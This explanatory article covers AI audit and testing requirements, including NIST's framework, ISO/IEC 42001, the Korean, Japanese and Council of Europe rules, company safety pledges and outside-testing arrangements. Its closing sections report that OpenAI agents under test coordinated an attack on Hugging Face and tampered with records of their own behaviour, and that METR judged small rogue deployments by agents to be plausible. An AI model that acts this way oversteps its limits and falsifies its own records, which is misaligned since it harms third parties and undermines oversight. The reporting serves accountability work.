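# Audit and testing requirements for AI systems: what governance frameworks ask for and what can be enforced

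## What an AI audit is and what makes a requirement binding

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, and the auditor reports a conclusion to someone. The idea comes from fields such as financial accounting, where outsiders examine a company's books so that investors do not have to take management's word. Academic work on auditing algorithms grew rapidly from around 2014, and lawmakers followed some years later. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, requires AI products for sensitive uses to be checked before they go on sale, and an Illinois law requires outside audits of the largest developers of advanced models. There are also many softer requirements, including technical standards, government guidance and AI companies'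 promises to test their models before release.

People who call for AI audits and tests often use the same words for different things. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to expose its weak points) used interchangeably in some places and as distinct terms in others. So a company can truthfully announce that outsiders assessed its product when they ran one test that the company chose, and a legislator who votes for audits may end up with a form that companies fill in themselves.

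### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and certification

Suppose a supplier builds a tool on top of a language model to rank job applicants. An employer buys it, feeds in CVs and cover letters, and gets back a ranked list of applicants with their scores.

An evaluation, or test, measures what the tool does under set conditions. Suppose the supplier runs 200 old applications through it, 100 from men and 100 from women, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer cannot tell from this ratio alone whether 0.75 is acceptable, or whether the people on the shortlist could do the job. The test may also be poor. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure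 what assessors want to measure.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Somebody has to define those requirements beforehand. Suppose the requirement is that no group's impact ratio may fall below 0.8, a rule of thumb in US employment law for spotting possible discrimination. The auditor can then report that the ranking tool fails. With a cut-off of 0.7, the same tool passes on the same data. Much of the argument over AI audits is about who sets such criteria and how strict they are.

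The criteria can also concern conduct. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation did what a law or its own published policy requires. If the supplier's policy requires a bias test every six months, the supplier passes by running the tests on schedule, even if every result is poor. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) contrasts this with a risk audit, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. The paper argued that compliance audits alone would give too little assurance about large language models, partly because few settled standards existed to comply with. That reason has weakened as laws and standards have arrived. But a single model still serves so many purposes that the rules of any one sector fit it badly, which was the paper's other reason.

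ISO and IEC use "conformity assessment" to mean any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, including testing, auditing and certification. In product law, the term usually means the procedure a provider follows before sale to show that a product meets the legal requirements. The term has this narrower meaning here.

At the end of such a process, an independent body may attest that the ranking tool meets the requirements, which ISO and IEC call certification. If the supplier attests this about its own tool, they call it a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's attestation that the certifier is competent and impartial. The assurance a certificate conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so an employer with a certified tool can still face a discrimination claim.

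### First, second and third parties

When the supplier tests its own ranking tool, it carries out a first-party check. ISO and IEC still classify the work as first-party if the supplier hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control.

A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) describes a scenario in which the buyer of a tool that scores job applicants asks the supplier for evidence of a bias audit. The audit shows that the tool may disadvantage people with disabilities. The buyer goes ahead but sends everyone who declares a disability to a manual review, and the supplier commits to a new audit every six months. No regulator takes part, and the buyer has leverage because it can refuse to deal with the supplier.

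A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives a worked example in which a company has built its own tool for sifting candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the systems, and finds that the tool favours applicants from a certain area, which may correlate with ethnicity or age. It then helps the developers fix the problem. This is useful to the company but puts the auditor in an awkward position, because at the next audit it will be assessing a fix it helped make.

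Independence is a matter of degree. Bogen looks at who controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are made public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessors whose job is to extend a developer's own capacity in specialised fields or busy periods, and who do little to evaluate the developer's safety claims. Insiders see more than outsiders do but have more reason to go easy on colleagues. Mökander and colleagues make independence part of their definition of an audit, but ISO and IEC do not, so a reader cannot tell from the word "audited" alone who did the auditing.

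Third parties also do two different jobs, generating facts and analysing evidence, which Buck distinguishes in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage. Buck thinks the two jobs require different skills and finds it odd that so much writing on AI audits merges them. The post's criticism extends to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The proposal deliberately combines the jobs, since its auditor would verify a company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.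 Separate specialists could do that work, and the proposal allows for consortia, but someone would still have to combine the findings.

### Auditing a model, a system or an organisation

The UK government illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-4, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that uses it. For the ranking tool, an auditor of the model might submit identical CVs under different names to the underlying language model and compare the scores. An auditor of the deployed system would examine the tool as the employer has set it up, including the employer's job criteria and cut-off score. An auditor of the organisation would look at people and procedures, such as who at the supplier can stop a release or whether the employer's recruiters ever overrule the ranking.

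A system that passes an audit at one level, such as the tool alone, may still fail at the next, such as the whole hiring decision. The same biased ranking tool does far more damage at an employer that interviews only the top ten applicants than at one that reads every application. Yet rules are often vague about what must be audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules do not settle whether the auditor must examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

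Mökander and colleagues recommend coordinated audits at all three levels. Brundage and colleagues put most weight on the organisation, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, for example if thieves copy it or if the developer relies on it internally. They warn against "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions drawn from testing one component as though it stood for the whole. The argument is sound, but a pass mark is much harder to write for the quality of a company's safety decisions than for an impact ratio.

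### The seven parts of a requirement

Any rule that asks for tests or audits has to settle seven matters. An imaginary city ordinance on ranking tools might settle them like this:

| Part | Question | Imaginary ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Who has the duty? | Every employer that uses a ranking tool for jobs in the city |
| Trigger | What sets the duty off? | First use of the tool, each major update, and every twelve months |
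| Criteria | What counts as passing? | No impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Checker | Who does the work? | An auditor with no financial tie to employer or supplier |
| Access | What may the checker see? | Applicant data, scores, and the model itself |
| Reporting | What comes out, and to whom? | Full report to the city, summary on the employer's website |
| Consequence | What follows from failure? | A daily fine, and no use of the tool until it passes |

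Defining which systems a requirement covers is fairly simple for single-purpose tools. For general-purpose models, legislators often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs in its most demanding class, while US state laws on "frontier" models start at 10^26, ten times as many. Training compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training ends, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, because capability relates more directly to risk. Their definition covers any model no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold moves whenever someone releases a better model.

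What triggers an audit matters because AI products change quickly. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they would add reviews after new releases and serious incidents to the periodic ones. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale of auditor access that runs from public documents, through the model itself, to everything the developer has. An employer that leases its ranking tool may be able to give its auditor only the lowest level of access, because the supplier holds the rest.

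An ordinance that lacks one of the elements in the table is still law, though it may achieve very little. New York City's law on hiring tools lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers their software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not say that the other 373 had broken the law, because any of them might have had no tool that it covers. The law is also weak on consequences. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that an employer whose audit reveals a disparity has no further obligation under it.

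### Degrees of legal force

The weakest kind of requirement is a recommendation, such as the UK government's guidance to employers, which anyone may ignore. A voluntary standard has no more legal force, but it is precise enough for an auditor to check against. As the UK government says, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A standard binds those who sign a contract that requires it. A company may also pledge publicly to do something, such as test every model before release. Breaking the pledge does some damage to its reputation, but the company chose the wording and can usually change it.

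Some voluntary documents help a company prove that it has obeyed the law. The EU's harmonised standards are one example. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) explains that European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A supplier may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself. An official code of practice can also help a company show compliance, with or without a formal presumption.

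The weakest legal duty is the duty to disclose. The supplier of the ranking tool might have to publish how it tests for bias, but it could comply by accurately describing poor tests. A duty to test goes further because the supplier must run tests, though it may design them and judge the results itself. A duty to be audited requires someone other than the supplier to do the checking. The strongest measure is a power to block, which lets an authority keep a product off the market or order its withdrawal, whereas breaching the other duties mostly leads to penalties after the fact.

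Whether an audit is legally required does not determine whether an outsider carries it out. The EU's AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, meaning those in listed uses such as hiring, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) shows that many providers may do the assessment themselves. They must use a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments, in only a few cases. A supplier with no legal duty to be audited may still pay for a thorough third-party audit because its customers insist on one.

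### Binding and enforceable

A requirement is binding if a legal duty exists. It is enforceable if someone has the power, information and staff to act on a breach. New York City's hiring law is binding, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found only one problem when it reviewed 32 published bias audits. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Comptroller attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

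Enforcement can therefore improve while the text of a law stays the same. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from that department, which now has more money and staff. The warning was about the department's enforcement in general, so it is weak evidence about hiring tools. The same month, the state's attorney general set up a unit for harms from AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

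Information is often the scarcest of the three. A regulator that waits for complaints depends on rejected applicants who may not know that software ranked them, let alone whether anyone audited it. For its *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, instead audited providers of AI recruitment tools against ordinary data protection law. It found cases with too little accuracy testing and recommended changes.

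A requirement with no legal force can still be binding in practice if a customer has the power to insist on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, which would give suppliers that want to sell to a ministry a strong reason to get audited. However, buyers mainly protect themselves. An employer will check that a ranking tool finds good candidates, but may take less interest in the ones it wrongly rejects.

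## Voluntary frameworks and certification

An employer that wants its supplier to test a ranking tool can name a published framework in the contract or ask for a certificate, which is easier than writing testing criteria from scratch. Governments, international organisations and standards bodies have produced plenty of both since 2019. Companies face no fine for ignoring them, and those that follow them usually decide for themselves what counts as passing.

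### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released the main American framework in January 2023 for organisations that design, build or use AI. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as "intended for voluntary use", although some US laws now reward companies that follow it.

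The framework divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it acts on the results. The supplier of a tool that ranks applicants might note under Map that the tool could disadvantage older applicants, test for that under Measure, and decide under Manage whether to fix the tool or withdraw it.

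NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the part of the framework that sets out its four functions. Its main statement on testing is that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". More detailed items call for the organisation to document its test sets and metrics, test under conditions similar to those of real use, evaluate fairness and bias, record any risk that it will not or cannot measure, and check how well its tests work.

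One item comes close to a pass mark, under which the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. But the organisation sets that tolerance. If two suppliers both measured an impact ratio of 0.75, one could release its tool and the other could hold it back, and both could truthfully say they had followed the framework. Organisations could also leave the item out, since they "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories".

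NIST writes that outside review "can improve the effectiveness of testing" and reduce conflicts of interest. The matching item under Measure calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" means that an expert from another team in the organisation is enough, which ISO and IEC would call a first-party check. The organisation documents the results but does not have to publish them. It also communicates about the system's impacts "more broadly", but NIST does not specify how broadly.

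In July 2024 NIST added a profile, a supplement that applies the framework to generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. NIST warned that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). NIST suggests red-teaming and field testing. The summary also recommends that companies using someone else's generative AI investigate the vendor and put service levels into the contract. Suppliers can keep using their old tests without breaking any rule, but customers can now cite a federal document that explains why those tests may not be enough.

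NIST was still revising the whole framework in August 2026. Part of the reason, according to a notice later added to the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is that the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text has a category on diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce and an item on the environmental impact of training models, so both look likely to change. The fate of the item on fairness and bias, which matters most for hiring tools, is less clear. NIST has also started on a profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

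Anyone looking for these documents may also see new terminology, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last changed the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name.

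### The OECD, the G7 and UNESCO

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are much more general than NIST's framework. Under the principles, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe", and everyone with an active role in a system's life should apply a "systematic risk management approach" at each phase. The principles do not specifically require companies to test their systems, although testing is an obvious way to manage risk, and they give no role to outside auditors. They do include traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can analyse the system's outputs later. An auditor would need these records, so following the principles makes an audit easier if someone else requires one.

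In October 2023, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should combine internal tests with "independent external testing measures" before and after release. They should also publish transparency reports on significant new releases, with details of their safety evaluations. The code does not specify how much access an outside tester should get, or what a developer should do when test results are poor.

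Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for this code. Developers fill in a questionnaire about their practices, including how they test their systems and whether they bring in outside experts, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit their answers.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It mainly addresses governments. Under the Recommendation, systems that may threaten human rights "should be broadly tested by AI actors" before release, if necessary in real-world conditions. Governments should also set out a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities, that includes external review. The assessments should be open to the public "where appropriate".

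An ethical impact assessment is broader than a test. UNESCO published a tool for it in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. The user answers questions about what the system is for, who could gain or lose from it, and how well it follows the Recommendation's principles. A city that wanted to rank applicants for council jobs would have to ask whether it should automate the ranking at all, a question that calculating an impact ratio would not settle. But two officials could fill in the same form honestly and reach opposite conclusions, because the answers depend so much on judgement.

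### AI Verify in Singapore

Singapore's government offers companies testing software called AI Verify, which it launched in 2022 and made open source the following year under a foundation it set up. The accompanying testing framework covers eleven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. For most of them, a company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence. For fairness, explainability and robustness, it can also run technical tests on the model.

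If the supplier of the ranking tool uses the toolkit, it loads its model and test data on its own computers, chooses a fairness metric, and receives a report that it may show to customers. The toolkit calculates the metric but sets no threshold, and the developers of AI Verify warn that a tested system may still be unsafe or biased. The supplier also chooses the test data, so a customer should ask where the 200 applications in the test came from before drawing conclusions from the result.

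The original toolkit suited conventional models that classify or score. For language models, the foundation released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, in 2024. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested deployed applications, not only the underlying models. They found that generic benchmarks were of little help in assessing the risks of a particular use, and they often had to create their own test data. The pilot was closer to a third-party check than anything in the basic AI Verify process, but participation was voluntary, and organisations with the most to hide had no reason to take part.

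### How the frameworks compare

The table covers what each document asks for, whether or not companies do it.

| Framework | Is testing recommended? | By whom? | When? | Is independence asked for? | Is publication asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Yes ("should") | The organisation | Before release and regularly in use | Optional ("and/or independent assessors") | No, only documentation |
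| OECD AI Principles | Only implied, through risk management | Anyone active in the system's life | At every phase | No | General information on capabilities and limits, not test results |
| G7 code of conduct | Yes | Developers of advanced systems | Before and after release | Yes, alongside internal tests | Yes, in transparency reports |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, where human rights may be at risk | Developers and users | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Yes, as external review | "Where appropriate" |
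| AI Verify | Yes, with a toolkit | The company, or a tester it hires | The company chooses | No | No, the company may share its report |

The G7 code has the most demanding wording, but it is aimed at a small group of companies, and the main evidence on whether they follow it is their own answers to a questionnaire. NIST's framework calls for less independence but describes the testing in more detail, so an employer could more easily copy it into a contract. The employer would have to replace "may" with "shall", because a clause saying the supplier "may" test would not oblige the supplier to do so. The employer would also have to add a metric and a threshold, which NIST does not provide.

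### Getting a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants more official backing than its own assurances can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work.

1. **Scope.** The supplier decides which products, teams and sites the management system covers. It might include the ranking tool and leave out a newer product that analyses video interviews. The certificate states the scope, and a buyer who does not read that line may think it covers more than it does.

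2. **Setting up the system.** The supplier assesses the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, and decides how to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The supplier goes through the list, and may leave out a control if it writes down a justification.

3. **Internal audit.** The supplier checks at planned intervals whether it meets the standard and its own rules. Employees can do this if they are not checking their own work. Senior managers then review the findings.

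4. **Stage 1 of the outside audit.** An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, looks at the scope and the internal audit, and judges whether the supplier is ready. Any gaps that turn up here are a warning of what could go wrong in stage 2.

5. **Stage 2.** The auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff and sample the records. If the supplier's rules require a bias test before each major update, they might pick three updates and ask for the test reports. A serious failure to meet the standard must be put right before certification, while for a minor one a credible plan is normally enough.

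6. **Certificate.** Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate normally lasts three years.

7. **Surveillance audits.** The auditors return at least once a year and look at part of the system. A full recertification audit follows before the certificate expires. If the supplier lets its procedures lapse, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

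Commercial certification bodies, rather than ISO and IEC, issue certificates, and the company under audit pays them. General rules already bar these bodies, among other things, from consulting on the management systems they certify. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which specifies what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should calculate audit time. Without these requirements, a certifier competing on price could send an auditor who knows information security but has never examined a machine-learning model.

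National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006. Where accreditation is not compulsory, firms without it can still sell certificates, so careful buyers also ask who accredited the supplier's certifier.

### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

The auditors examine how the supplier manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier to define how it will verify and validate its systems and by what criteria, but it sets no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. A supplier that sets its own minimum impact ratio at 0.7, records its reasons and measures 0.75 has followed its procedure and can get the certificate, though its tool would fail the imaginary city ordinance.

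A good auditor might question whether 0.7 is consistent with the supplier's own assessment of the risks to applicants. But the auditor would be judging whether the supplier's reasoning is coherent, and would not normally run the tool on new applications. Certification is therefore closer to a compliance audit than to an evaluation. The timing differs too, because a certificate lasts three years and the supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period. If the supplier's procedure for handling updates is sound, the certificate stays valid even though no outsider has tested the new version.

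An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful. A certified supplier should be able to say who approved the last release and produce the test report, and an outside tester could start from those records. A company that cannot find its own test results is unlikely to have acted on them. However, the certificate is not a test result for the product. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so certification under it creates no presumption that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act.

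### Japan's AI Promotion Act

A framework passed as law can also be voluntary in substance. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. The government must draw up a national plan and issue guidelines in line with international norms. It can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Under the Act, companies should cooperate with government policy, but the Act does not require them to test or audit anything and contains no penalties. Other Japanese laws, including data protection law, still apply to AI.

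### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has firmer duties. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The last two can overlap. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the US think tank Stimson Center, one system may fall under both Article 32, on high-performance AI, and Articles 33 to 35, on high-impact AI.

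Article 32 applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in US state laws on frontier models. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They report these steps to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty to assess risk is binding, but developers carry out the assessment themselves and no outside auditor has to confirm the result.

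Under Korea's AI Framework Act, companies that offer high-impact AI must only "endeavour" to have it checked and certified beforehand, and public bodies are to give certified products preference when they buy. The Act uses similar wording for assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights. When the detailed rules were still in draft, Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reported that the ministry planned to offer consulting and financial support to companies that seek certification or carry out impact assessments.

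Fines under South Korea's AI Basic Act are small, at most 30 million won (around $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating a corrective order or refusing an inspection, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore mainly risks a fine if it then disobeys a ministry order to comply.

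For now, even that is unlikely. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the government rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to hold off on fines. Cooley gives the grace period as one year. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, puts it at "at least one year" and says the ministry will generally defer investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Deferring investigations matters more than deferring fines of this size, because without investigations the ministry may not find out who is ignoring the law.

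IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary from before the Act took effect, argued that the government had made the law ineffective by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope. It predicted that the pause on fines would last several years. The pause officially announced so far is shorter, though the words "at least" allow for an extension. The criticism is fair for 2026, but the duties are already law, and the ministry can start enforcing them without going back to parliament.

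### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the treaty creates binding obligations, but they fall on states, which must pass or keep their own laws to meet them.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the treaty. Under Article 16, each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation, and must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant modifications. "Require" is strong wording, but "where appropriate" lets each state decide which systems need tests. The treaty does not call for independent testers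 or published results. The Council of Europe's accompanying explanatory report (2024) is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, a state may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the obligations through its AI Act. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

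Each state must set up an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must also report regularly to a conference of the member states. States settle disagreements about what the treaty requires through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty does not fine governments that fail to require tests. Courts might still use the text, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law article, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of human rights standards.

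The treaty had not entered into force by late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, but the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Treaty Database, a Dutch government register, listed only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. The treaty takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force in April 2027.

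## Company pledges and outside testing by agreement

Developers of the most advanced models have also made their own pledges, usually at a government's request. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The first commitment was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for risks such as misuse and threats to national security. The companies could still choose the outside testers, decide how much to show them, and release a model whatever the testers found.

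At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which some US states have since made compulsory. They also promised to consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" when assessing risks, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part. A company that involves no outsiders could keep this last promise by saying so.

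### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to assess public evidence that the sixteen signatories met the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero.

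The study scored companies only on what they had disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company that describes a superficial test in detail may also score better than one that runs a thorough test and publishes nothing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, also sends companies a survey. It compared eight companies in the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, and its expert panel gave none an overall grade above C+. One indicator covers outside testing before release, and the institute found some account of such testing for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

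The five accounts describe very different arrangements. OpenAI listed nine outside testers for its model GPT-5, including the UK and US government institutes and Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder. None had continuous access for more than three weeks. Google DeepMind gave at least one tester three to five weeks of access and switched off the model's safety filters. But it did not name its testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports. xAI did not name its testers either. Z.ai used a research academy under China's industry ministry.

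Publication rights also varied. Anthropic's testers could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text, while Z.ai's testers needed no approval once the model was released. OpenAI had the final say over which findings appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

A survey fills some of the gaps in public documents, but the companies supply the answers themselves, and the answers do not show whether a company changed anything after a bad result. The phrase "before release" can also mislead. Future of Life Institute researchers recorded that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company, which would have been too late if the model had been dangerous to OpenAI itself.

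### More access for outside testers

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These teams use their own methods. But a tester who can only send questions to a model does not see how the company trained it or what the model has done inside the company.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's control, but could not make them very robust. Meta's participation also shows how quickly an index can become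 outdated, since the company's entry was blank a few months earlier.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills found a way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to analyse what the agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

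METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but after the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller datasets. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

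OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Free computing is less of a temptation than a fee, because the investigators used it for the investigation. But it still made them dependent on OpenAI, since few non-profits could easily raise $400,000 for a few weeks' work.

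OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, including its dates. METR gives these as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune gives 7 to 13 July, the period that nearly all the transcripts cover. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore report how the agents had behaved, but not how well OpenAI had responded.

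METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on 26 August. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

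*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was at least partly independent of OpenAI. The investigators told the public that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack and that some had tampered with records of their own behaviour, which a company with full control of the text would probably have toned down. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that nobody should call such a report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it, end the arrangement or refuse access in future. The investigators concede part of this criticism. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

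The investigators had no power to demand a document, question an employee or extend the dates. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to work with the data from their first visit. Their agreement also gave them no right to investigate the next incident, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to check that it did. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

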